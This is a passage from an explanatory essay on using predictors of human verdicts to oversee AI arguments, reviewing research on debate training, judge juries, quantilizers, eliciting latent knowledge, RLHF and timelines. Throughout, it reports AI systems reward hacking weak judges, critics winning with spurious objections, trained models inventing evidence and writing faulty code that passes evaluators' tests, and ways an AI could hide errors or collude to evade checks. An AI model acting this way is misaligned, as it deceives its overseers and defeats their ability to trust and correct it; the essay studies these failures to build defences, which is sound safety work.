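A promising recent defence gives the judge an assistant as capable as the system being judged. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was correct, and its verdicts were the reward. The researchers used the correct answers only to see what was going wrong, except in one comparison run that trained on them directly.

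In the baseline, one player wrote a solution, the judge voted on it eight times, and the player's reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, a critic trained from the same model argued that the solution was wrong before the judge voted, and the critic's reward was the share of unfavourable votes.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
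| Judge who also reads a critic | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Training with a critic closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on the correct answers. After the single player's accuracy peaked, it fell while the reward kept rising, because the player had learned to write text aimed at persuading the judge instead of solving the problem. One such habit appeared in about 90% of its solutions less than a third of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more training steps. A developer without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training, so this stability matters more than the two-point gain.

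But the critic can exploit the judge as well. In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the players. Limits of 50 to 150 words on each critique stabilised the training, although the critic still occasionally dominated at 150 words. Such limits may also leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues also mention concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training raised accuracy but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

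Debate training also needed more steps to reach its peak, partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable and used only half of each batch to train the solver. Versions with a fixed critic, which doesn't learn during training, did no better than the baseline.

People can judge more accurately when they compare two pieces of work than when they score them, but when Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions at once, training exploited the judge faster than in the baseline. They also found that when they weakened the judge, adding a third turn, in which the solver answered the critic, made up for much of the lost accuracy.

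The judge in these experiments was a model giving its own opinion rather than predicting anyone else's, and mathematics has clear right answers, but the lesson for argument networks is still fairly direct. Operators could train a critic to find nodes where the predictor overstates approval, and ask reviewers to settle a sample of its complaints. The benefit would come mainly from fewer wrong approvals. In the three pairings of models where Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped, it cut the rate at which the judge approved wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in the rate at which the judge rejected right ones. Wrong approvals do more damage in training because they reward flawed reasoning, whereas wrong rejections only withhold a reward. One critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

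Combining a judge's verdicts on random parts of the input may provide some of the same benefit with even less computation. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a small study in which AI systems reveal parts of images to a judge, found that a fixed judge became less accurate as a single adviser grew more capable, but not when two opponents faced each other. It also found that debate did only slightly better than combining the same judge's verdicts on random parts of the image. The opponent seems to have helped mainly by making the judge harder to exploit, rather than by guiding it to the truth.

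### Systematic errors and juries

If a judge is reliably wrong about the question on which a debate ends, an honest opponent can't prevent the wrong verdict. In the prime-counting example from the original debate proposal, the players narrow a huge claim down to a single number. A dishonest player can win by steering the dispute to a number about which the judge is wrong every time, even if the judge is rarely wrong about others. Voudouris, Witte and Akata made this argument in a 2026 paper on recursive debate, in which a question is split repeatedly. Carro and colleagues summarize the paper as arguing that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a related paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased and context-sensitive judgment among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

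A jury helps less when its members share more of their errors. In the earlier example, an AI writes 500 versions of an unsound step. If each of five judges wrongly approves 1% of versions and their errors are independent, a majority wrongly approves only about 0.001%, and the search succeeds about 0.5% of the time. If the five share just a tenth of their errors, it succeeds about 39% of the time. The AI doesn't have to know which errors they share, since the search finds them.

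The tests described earlier showed that judges built from language models share far more than a tenth. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models repeated 82 of 83 confident errors made by a different kind of judging model. Choosing judges whose errors differ would help, but as Laddha and colleagues observe, that requires knowing which cases each judge gets wrong, which nobody knows when the system is in use.

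Carro and colleagues also tested juries of people. When groups voted after a debate, with votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3%, the best result of any group method they tried. No group method significantly improved the overall accuracy of language-model judges, and going from three judges to seven made no significant difference. Discussion raised the accuracy of a varied panel of seven models from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of a single model, judges in the minority gave up correct views more often than wrong ones.

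These results favour varied panels over larger ones, but the varied panels differed in both their models and the personas the researchers gave them, so either could be the cause. The debaters also argued for assigned statements and did not search for claims that would fool the jury. Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider that worst case crucial, but it remains untested. A predictor could imitate a diverse jury by forecasting the verdicts of reviewers with different training and habits, though each kind of reviewer would need its own dataset of human judgments. This approach would be failing if real reviewers found that nodes with unanimous predicted approval were no safer than nodes with a bare majority.

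### Fresh labels and retraining

The most direct defence is to show reviewers a sample of the nodes the search has produced and compare their verdicts with the forecasts. These labels reveal more than the same number on ordinary nodes because errors are more common among nodes the search has selected. If 5% of the optimised nodes are errors, 60 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The sample has to come from the nodes that the AI's final arguments depend on, and operators should draw it from searches of several lengths. The clearest sign of overoptimisation is a gap between predicted and actual approval that widens as the search gets longer.

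A careful AI could keep that gap small, because it needs only one bad node in a network of 1,000. Random checks would probably miss that node, so operators would have to look hardest at the nodes that every line of the argument passes through. Reviewers also produce fresh labels slowly, at the rates described earlier, and they can't label any node that operators refuse to show people.

Developers can then retrain the predictor on the new labels and let the AI search again. Gao and colleagues worked out what this should achieve, assuming that *α* and *β* stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. If *k* rounds each cover a distance of *d*/*k*, the total gain is *k* times the gain from one round:

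*R* = *k* × (*d*/*k*)(*α* − *β* ln(*d*/*k*)) = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d* + *β* ln *k*)

Retraining therefore adds *βd* ln *k*. Each doubling of the number of labelling rounds adds the same amount, so going from four rounds to eight helps only as much as going from one to two. The extra term does not change the losses from noise. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula, and they expect it to fail if the rounds become too short.

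The predictor also has to be tested again after each round of retraining, because the earlier results were evidence about the old version. Repeating the test for an error rate of 0.01% would take another 7,500 hours of reviewers' time each round. Developers will be tempted to reuse the old test cases, but these provide little evidence about errors that the new training has introduced. If retraining is making the predictor more robust, the AI should take longer to find an error in each round than in the one before. If the AI finds new errors just as quickly, the developers are only fixing individual cases.

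### Penalties for uncertainty and limits on search

A score function can deduct points when the predictor is unsure, for instance by using the lower end of a range of probabilities. This gives the AI less reason to use unfamiliar nodes, which seem to cause most overoptimisation. However, sound but unusual steps also lose points, and because small deductions compound over a long chain, even a modest penalty could block most long arguments.

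With the penalty in place, the AI gains most from nodes where the predictor is wrong but gives a narrow range. The 82 shared errors above suggest that several models can give the same wrong answer with high confidence. Operators can watch for this by checking nodes with narrow ranges separately. If reviewers object to those nodes more often than the lower ends of the ranges allow, the uncertainty estimates are no longer reliable.

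Operators could instead limit the search by capping the number of candidates or stopping training early. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving far from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warned that the result might depend on their settings.

Quantilizers provide a more principled limit. They pick at random from the best few per cent of options instead of taking the best one. Suppose the predictor wrongly gives high scores to one in a million of the steps that an AI would ordinarily write. Even if all of those steps are in the top 1% by predicted approval, they make up only one in 10,000 of that group, so a random pick has at most a 0.01% chance of being one of them. Always taking the highest-scoring step could select an error every time. With random picks, a network of 1,000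 nodes has at most a 10% chance of including any error, but its arguments are weaker than the AI could have found.

This guarantee depends on the ordinary steps not being aimed at fooling the predictor. An AI that already tries to fool the predictor when it writes its first draft has searched for the predictor's errors before anyone counts the candidates. Any cap on candidates has the same weakness, because a capable model can consider and discard many versions in its reasoning and then submit one.

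Limits on search also conflict with Barstad's design, which assumes an AI that tries as hard as it can to score highly on either side of a question. If an AI with a small search budget fails to argue for a falsehood, its failure is only weak evidence that no such argument would score well. Developers could limit the search when the AI produces arguments for use, and remove the limit when testing how much wiggle room the rules leave. A limit is too loose if, at that level of search, reviewers' approval is already falling while predicted approval still rises.

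### Fixed forms of argument

Templates reduce the number of things an AI can try. If a node must follow one of a short list of forms, with a few words allowed in each slot, the 50,000 versions in the earlier example might shrink to 500. At an error rate of 0.01%, the search would then succeed 4.9% of the time instead of 99.3%. Developers can also test each form thoroughly, because there are few of them. However, templates make networks longer and exclude sound arguments that fit no form.

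In the closest experiment, Kenton and colleagues had a single player write its solutions in numbered steps with length limits. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell rapidly. They suspect that the formatting used capacity the player needed for the mathematics. However, their judge read the whole solution and voted on the final answer, whereas reviewers in an argument network judge each step alone, so the experiment did not test templates for that use. It does suggest that tidy formatting alone offers no protection. A template would be too loose if errors clustered in the free text it still allows, or if a claim and its opposite both scored highly.

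### Arguments that survive some errors

All these defences try to reduce the predictor's errors or keep the AI away from them. UK AISI proposes a debate rule that accepts some errors as unavoidable. Before the debate continues, the critic picks a class of questions covering at most a small share *ε* of an agreed distribution. The critic may then replace the judge's answer to any of these questions with any other answer. If both players have unlimited ability, the other side can win only with an argument that holds no matter which answers, up to that share, are wrong. A score function for networks could give an opponent the same right to overrule predictions.

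The rule may be too strict for specialised subjects. If the agreed distribution covers a million equally likely nodes and *ε* is 0.1%, the opponent can overrule 1,000 of them, enough to remove an entire 1,000-node argument. A commenter on the post raised a version of this objection, with the example of questions about whether a particular program ever halts.

Choosing *ε* is also difficult, because it should exceed the true error rate, which nobody knows for questions without a checkable answer. One suggestion in the replies under the post is to estimate that rate by having larger teams of experts spend more time on some of the questions. The other is to raise *ε* until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little. The second method gives the largest safety margin that still allows useful progress, but that margin may be smaller than the predictor's true error rate when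 an AI searches for its errors.

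## When predictions are right but people can be misled

A predictor that made no errors would still be dangerous, because an AI could use it to find false steps in an argument that most reviewers would approve. Comparing the forecasts with real verdicts would reveal no problem, because they would match. Hiding the arguments from people would not help either, because the predictor would still score the false steps highly. This is one form of the worry that a misaligned superintelligent system might understand people too well.

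### A model of what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that an AI operates to protect a diamond. One part of the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge some of these predicted videos, a model learns to predict their judgments, and the AI searches for actions whose video people would like. It may find actions that keep the diamond safe, or ones that swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera. Even if the diamond is gone, the model's prediction is correct, because people who saw the video would say that the diamond was safe.

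The part that predicted the video must have taken the tampering into account, or it could not have known what the camera would show. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a "reporter" that uses this internal information to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. The obvious way to train it is on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. But two very different reporters would do equally well in those cases:

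- A direct translator converts the AI's information into terms that people use. If the AI keeps track of what is at every point in space, for instance, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether its position is inside the vault.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions.

The two give different answers only when the tampering is too sophisticated for people to notice, and then the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. If people mislabel a few training cases, training will even favour the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

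*ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's follow-up to its original report, discusses a possible fix. Developers could reward reporters whose answers change when the AI's internal state changes, since a simulator that uses only the video would ignore that state. However, a reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider consistent with the video, then answer as if that situation were real. Its answers would vary with the internal state without revealing anything about it.

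A predictor of verdicts is a human simulator by design. This is less worrying in an argument network, because reviewers judge only whether a conclusion follows from listed assumptions, and they can see everything that bears on that question. A careful reviewer would reject the step from "the camera shows a diamond" to "the diamond is in the vault", because the camera might be faulty. The network would need a further assumption, such as "nobody has tampered with the camera", but reviewers can't check that either and can only say whether it sounds plausible. The problem returns wherever a network depends on facts that reviewers can't observe. Arguments about mathematics and code depend on fewer such facts than arguments like this one.

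### The case for not modelling people

A more radical response is to build AI systems that know as little as possible about people. Kumar and Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that safety researchers should put more effort into such systems. Their main reason is that modelling people makes it harder to check an AI's work independently.

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI that designs a transport network for a new city. People inspect its designs for test cities and find that they look good. If the AI has no model of human judgment, the designs probably look good because they are good, but an AI with such a model may have found designs that merely look good. They compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject, so that a high mark is weaker evidence of what the student knows.

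Suppose half of the designs an AI considers are good, and 90% of the good ones look good to inspectors. If only 10% of the bad designs look good, then 90% of the designs that pass inspection are good. If the AI shapes its designs to please inspectors, so that 80% of the bad ones look good too, only 53% of those that pass are good. The inspectors' approval is then much weaker evidence that a design is good, even though they are as careful as before.

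Avoiding human models would not completely remove the problem, because developers who keep revising a system until its output passes inspection are also selecting for output that fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker, since it acts only when developers inspect and revise the system, while an AI that models people can select for approval all the time.

They also worry about mistakes by developers. A psychological model makes it easier to find the errors people will make and the loopholes they will overlook, so a small change could turn a system that predicts people into one that manipulates them. A system that understands human values could also do more harm if a bug reversed its goal, and outsiders could gain influence over it by threatening those values. Detailed models of people might also have morally relevant experiences of their own, or contain parts that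 pursue goals.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge several difficulties with their proposal. Useful tasks are hard to specify without referring to what people want, and even puzzles reveal something about the people who wrote them. Systems that model people may also perform better than systems that don't. An AI overseen by people will tend to learn about its overseers, so keeping it ignorant of people could mean giving up some of that oversight. They conclude that developers should either model people very well or not at all, and should decide early.

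For language models, that decision has largely been made. Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI trained on human text and video to be much more likely to model people than one trained in an artificial world. Developers who refused to build a predictor of verdicts would avoid improving that knowledge of people or making it easier to use, but language models would keep what they have already learned.

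In Barstad's scheme, an AI writes arguments to get high predicted approval. If reviewers then approve a sample of them, this confirms that the predictor is accurate but is weak evidence that the arguments' steps are sound. Operators still need checks that don't depend on approval.

### What happened when models trained for approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on human feedback teaches a model to mislead people. This training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually uses a reward model in place of human raters. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words) and argued for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide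 whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

For the reading task, the researchers tried a reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments and a general one trained on people's preferences between chatbot answers. The table shows how the evaluators' judgments changed after training. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

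| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely made the models' answers more correct. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it, so they had not become lazier. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One of these programs passed every test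 the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. Before training, the model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the first test that evaluators tried.

Wen and colleagues noticed that evaluators of programs usually tried a few simple tests, so they rewarded a model for any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This crude rule correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as strongly as two evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and more strongly than the program's actual correctness did (0.49). The rule thus predicted human judgment fairly well, and the model trained on it learned to write faulty programs that real people approved.

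Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute much of this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and encouraged the model to exploit its reward. In the reading task, the software cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked enough information to determine the answer. A model can hardly learn to answer correctly from such examples, but it can still learn to sound convincing.

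Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model. The misleading behaviour disappeared when they used a newer language model and more realistic settings, and training greatly improved the model's accuracy when they also fixed the main bugs. They did not rerun the other two settings, and they don't dispute the general claim that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary chatbots.

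They may be more informative about argument networks. A model that can't see the relevant passage is much like an AI that has to argue for a false claim, because neither can win approval by being right. Barstad's method deliberately has an AI argue for false claims half the time.

### How much influence comes from knowing people

If predicting people gave an AI great power over them, then AI systems with more information about a person should be much more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested this in experiments on political attitudes. Participants rated their attitude from 0 to 100 and explained it before talking to an AI. The researchers then personalised the AI in one of three ways:

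- They put the participant's rating and explanation in the AI's instructions.
- They trained the AI on conversations that included this material and nine facts about each participant, such as age, gender and party.
- They trained a reward model on the same information and used it to choose the response most likely to persuade that participant.

The third method is the closest to using a predictor of verdicts against people. Yet the gains from personalisation were small compared with those from larger models and from training aimed at persuasion. The amount of information in the AI's messages mattered more. Each additional piece of information went with an increase in persuasion of 0.30 percentage points. This is a correlation across different versions of the AI, and its estimated strength of 0.76 is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.05 to 0.99.

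These results suggest that arguments that work on most people are currently a bigger danger than arguments tailored to one person. In an argument network, an AI may therefore not need to know who the reviewers are to mislead them, and adding reviewers may not help much if the same argument misleads them all. Short nodes at least leave less room to flood reviewers with information. But the results may not hold for better predictors. As described earlier, current models are poor at predicting how one person will differ from the average, so personalisation may have added little because the models could not make good use of the personal information.

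Predicting people's average response is already enough for some kinds of misuse. The large *Nature* study described earlier used GPT-4 to forecast how messages would change people's answers. Anyone who can make such forecasts could write many misleading messages and publish only the one with the largest predicted effect, without running an experiment that might attract attention.

A simple calculation gives a sense of how much this selection could achieve. If the true effects of 100 messages follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the best message would shift opinion by about 2.5 points on average. If the forecasts have a correlation of *r* with the true effects, the message with the highest forecast would shift opinion by about 2.5*r* points on average. That is about 2.1 points at a correlation of 0.85, the figure from the earlier version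 of the study, and 1 point at 0.4. The correlation would probably be lower for 100 versions of the same message than for messages from many different experiments, because the versions would differ less.

Predictors could also become useful for misleading people before they are good enough to help oversee AI, because misuse requires less accuracy. A propagandist only needs to know which message is most persuasive, so it would not matter that GPT-4 tends to overestimate the size of effects.

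### Using the same knowledge against deception

Barstad accepts that a superintelligent system could understand people better than they understand themselves, but argues that people are predictable when they get things right as well as when they make mistakes. A system that can predict what will fool people can also predict when they are hard to fool, and operators could reward it for using that ability to write the rules.

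Barstad compares the situation to magic. Magicians can perform a vast number of tricks using a much smaller number of techniques. An audience can rule out many tricks at once by supplying the cup and ball, banning cards and filming everything in slow motion, and another magician would be the best person to write such rules.

In an argument network, the rules form the score function. They might allow only short algebraic steps and count only the predicted verdicts of mathematicians who rarely accept contradictory claims. Barstad would divide the work among several AI systems with different rewards. One writes arguments and earns points for high scores, so it will use deceptive arguments if they score well. Others propose score functions and earn more points if nobody can use their function to support contradictory claims. Further systems earn points by finding such contradictions. None of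 the systems has to aim for the truth, provided that each tries hard to earn its points.

Operators would judge a score function by its wiggle room and its reach. Wiggle room is the extent to which arguments for contradictory claims can both score highly. Reach is the range of questions on which an AI can produce a high-scoring argument for at least one side. A function that rejected every argument would have no wiggle room but also no reach. Barstad expects that operators may have to give up some reach to reduce wiggle room, for instance by banning ambiguous terms. Low wiggle room may be possible in mathematics and computer science but hard to achieve elsewhere.

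### A test with 200 claims

To measure both properties, operators could choose 200 claims about programs, such as "this program stops on every input". An AI writes the best argument it can for each claim and for each claim's negation, which makes 400 networks. A network passes if it scores above a chosen threshold. The table gives invented results for three score functions.

| | Lenient function | Strict function | Biased function |
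|---|---|---|---|
| Only the true side passes | 168 claims | 90 claims | 80 claims |
| Only the false side passes | 2 claims | 0 claims | 10 claims |
| Both sides pass | 24 claims | 0 claims | 0 claims |
| Neither side passes | 6 claims | 110 claims | 110 claims |
| **Wiggle room** (both sides pass) | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| **Reach** (at least one side passes) | 97% | 45% | 45% |

Under the lenient function, 218 networks pass, and 26 of them argue for something false. An operator who asked for only one side of each question would get no warning about those 26. Asking for both sides exposes 24 of them, because in those cases the true side also passes.

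The strict function settles fewer than half of the questions but produces no contradictions. This is good evidence, but not proof, because with no contradictions among 90 settled claims, the rate for similar claims could still be as high as about 3.3% (at 95% confidence). The result also depends on the AI trying equally hard on both sides. If it deliberately wrote weak arguments for the 24 false sides, the lenient function would appear to have no wiggle room. Barstad hopes that competition will prevent this, since a rival AI could earn points by finding the arguments that the first one held back. But if both AIs gained from hiding those arguments, the arguments could stay hidden.

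The biased function is a harder problem because it has the same wiggle room and reach as the strict one but supports the false side of ten claims. Checking its conclusions against known answers might not reveal these errors. If operators know the right answers to only 120 of the claims, and all ten errors are among the other 80, the biased function passes that check too.

### Consistent but false

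Barstad agrees that the absence of contradictions is necessary but not sufficient for trusting a score function. How much evidence that absence provides depends on the kind of error.

Bad reasoning tends to produce contradictions quickly. The division by zero described earlier leads in a few lines to 2 = 1, and from there to any equation. A score function that accepted this step would let an AI argue both that 97 is prime and that it isn't. Measuring wiggle room would reveal the problem even if every reviewer had missed the error.

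False assumptions may leave no such trace. If all reviewers would accept "nobody has tampered with the camera" and reject its negation, the AI can argue only that the diamond is safe, so there is no wiggle room even if the diamond is gone. A false assumption produces a visible contradiction only if it conflicts with something that operators can check or that reviewers also accept. Such conflicts are common with code, because anyone can run a program and compare its output with what the argument predicts. Barstad proposes that AI systems look for these conflicts by extending each other's networks until two high-scoring nodes contradict each other.

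### Restricting the score function

A biased score function could also come from the AI that proposed it. In Barstad's analysis, a score function can have low wiggle room for any of three reasons. It may pick out the conditions under which people judge well, which is what operators want. It may be intelligent enough to decide for itself which conclusions to favour. Or its code may contain a bias towards certain conclusions. Barstad would limit what AI systems can propose so that the last two become difficult:

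- **Short code and little computing power.** A small program has no room for intelligence or for a long list of favoured conclusions. It can still call on the separate predictor of verdicts, which doesn't count towards the limit.
- **Approved questions.** The function can use predicted answers only to a short list of questions, perhaps 40. Otherwise, an AI that wanted to show that P equals NP could deduct points from any node if reviewers would answer yes to "Is it concluded here that P≠NP?"
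- **Limited information.** The part that scores a node doesn't see the rest of the network, and the part that scores the network doesn't see what the nodes are about. Neither part should be able to tell which conclusion it is helping.
- **Prepared building blocks.** People define the parts from which an AI can build the function, instead of letting it write code freely.

An AI might also suggest new questions for the approved list. Operators could accept a question only if the software predicts that reviewers would judge it no more likely to favour a particular conclusion than those already on the list. A systematic error in the predictions could then affect both the scores and the rules for calculating them.

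These restrictions should put a biased function at a disadvantage. A general question, such as whether a step uses an undefined term, can block bad arguments on many subjects, while a question aimed at one conclusion blocks very few. A biased function would still need all the general questions and would have to use part of its limited allowance on the extra one, so an unbiased function could score better.

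Barstad would test the restrictions by asking AI systems to find high-scoring score functions that allow contradictory conclusions. In the example above, the strict function and the biased one are each consistent, but they support opposite sides of ten claims. If both satisfy the restrictions and get a high score, the restrictions leave room for bias. The operators would know this even without knowing which function is right.

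A critic of the proposal asked why restrictions would help if the people who write them don't understand what they are doing. Barstad answers that operators can test their assumptions by trying many sets of restrictions. If the assumptions are right, the permitted score functions should agree more as the restrictions become stricter, and the restrictions that people trust most should increase agreement most. If the assumptions are wrong, AI systems should be able to find permitted functions that support opposite conclusions. Barstad thinks a false conclusion is unlikely to survive this test, because the restrictions would have to rule out every function that supports the truth on that question while still allowing functions that get nearly everything else right.

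This is a reasonable response to bias that an AI has slipped into the code. It is less convincing for reviewers' own mistakes, because every permitted function relies on predictions of the same people's verdicts. If nearly everyone accepts a false assumption about the camera, all the functions will give the same wrong answer, even under stricter rules about code length.

### Agreement as a substitute for truth

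Another critic rejects the idea that people's ability to evaluate arguments can be a source of truth, even under carefully chosen conditions. On this view, a good reasoner considers arguments on both sides and treats them as drafts. A method that requires arguments for only one conclusion does not let an AI report that the evidence is mixed.

Barstad replies that the alternatives, such as experiments and computer programs, also need interpretation, and that people rely on arguments to decide what the results show. Barstad also distinguishes arguments that make a claim seem more likely from arguments that firmly establish that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Only the second kind needs to be free of contradictions. A network can still deal with mixed evidence, because its conclusion can be "this is probably true", as long as each step towards that conclusion is firm.

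The reply shows that human judgment is hard to avoid, but not that it is reliable enough. Barstad's most promising way to rely on it less is to have reviewers judge general rules of inference instead of every step that uses them. A computer can then apply the accepted rules and check the result. A proof of 100,000 steps might use only 20 rules, leaving an AI far fewer human judgments to exploit. People would still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they think it means. For example, a computer can confirm that a program never writes outside a certain folder, but a reviewer could wrongly accept that this makes the program safe.

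## Whether such software could be ready in time

A predictor is ready in time if developers have built and tested it before people need it. People need it once they rely on AI work that nobody has checked properly, or once that work is too hard to check without help. They can start relying on the work while they could still check it themselves, because reliance depends on how hurried they are as well as on what the AI can do. This reliance has arguably begun in software, since nobody on the Claude Code team keeps a complete mental model of a program that Claude mostly writes.

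The deadline also recurs with each new model, because developers have to test the predictor again in case the new model can find errors that the previous one could not. As 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out, when models arrive faster, people have less time to verify that each one is safe before it helps build the next. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026.

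Barstad's full method can't be finished very early either, because it needs an AI of roughly human ability to write the arguments. *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?* recommends containing that AI "too early rather than too late". Operators would then have to get the method working before a system arrives that they can't contain. Barstad leans, though without much confidence, towards expecting very rapid progress at that stage, which would leave them little time.

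### Reasons for optimism

Barstad is unsure whether the software will be ready in time, but is somewhat optimistic. One reason is that developers can test any predictor by asking people for their own judgments. The proposal also works with any kind of predictor, so developers can try several designs at once. These are better reasons to think someone could build a predictor than to think it would be ready soon. In a draft, Barstad gives the techniques good odds of solving the alignment problem in theory, but not necessarily in practice, partly because time and computing power are limited.

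Two stronger arguments suggest that such software could be ready in time. Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, so they pick up some ability to predict people even when nobody trains them to do it. GPT-4, for example, predicted the results of social-science experiments about as well as pooled human forecasts did. A first predictor can also be narrow. It might cover only a few kinds of algebraic step and one panel of reviewers, and abstain on everything else.

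AI can also do some of the development work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that, on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the company's coding agents succeeded without help 23% of the time in March 2026 and 46% of the time in October. But AI can't speed up the reviewers in the same way. Suppose a 12-month project consists of six months of programming and training and six months of collecting verdicts. If AI makes the programming and training four times as fast, the project still takes seven and a half months.

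### Whether newer models predict people better

The evidence so far doesn't show that models get better at predicting individuals as their general ability grows. If skill at predicting people did grow this way, a good predictor might arrive at about the same time as the systems that need overseeing. As described earlier, newer models predicted the Twin-2K-500 participants' answers hardly better than the original digital twins did, and GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4.1 at estimating which exam questions students find difficult. These comparisons cover few models and none of the strongest from late 2026, so they are too limited for estimating a rate of improvement.

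Targeted methods, such as selecting the relevant parts of people's records and fine-tuning on past experiments, have helped more. Developers who want to predict verdicts should therefore start collecting them now, rather than count on the next general model to predict them well.

AI may also improve more slowly at judging arguments than at programming. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two tests by METR, the organisation that studied maintainers' verdicts on code. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. These results may not apply to the predictor, because scoring an argument well is a different skill from predicting how a reviewer would score it, and philosophy is less precise than algebra. But if AI learns to do research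 before it learns to judge arguments, the systems that need overseeing could arrive before the predictor.

Even if models learn to predict people's judgments early, the first to do so may be models that nobody trusts. Developers could instead fine-tune an older model that they have studied for longer. Present evidence suggests that they would lose little accuracy in predicting individuals' judgments. But the older model might be less robust, because smaller reward models failed sooner when another model optimised against them.

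### How fast the deadline is approaching

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

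The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

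Time horizons mostly measure software tasks, not the prediction of people, and they don't show when AI work becomes too hard to check. The AI Futures Project has a similar difficulty in forecasting automated programming. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that a huge weakness of their earlier method is that nobody knows which time horizon, if any, would let a company replace its programmers.

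In November the group moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Once a company has one, it would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The table shows when the superhuman researcher would arrive according to several of their methods.

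| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, adjusted to match AI's estimated effect on research speed in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's judgment about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's effect on software research | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
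| Extending staff members' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced this update most. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders can't fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

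The group's forecasts have also moved a long way in both directions. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that the group had delayed its forecast for superintelligence to 2034. In August, even the member who expected the fastest progress gave less than a 4% chance to the effect on research speed that the group now infers from METR's estimate. An organisation planning a predictor should therefore prepare for several possible dates.

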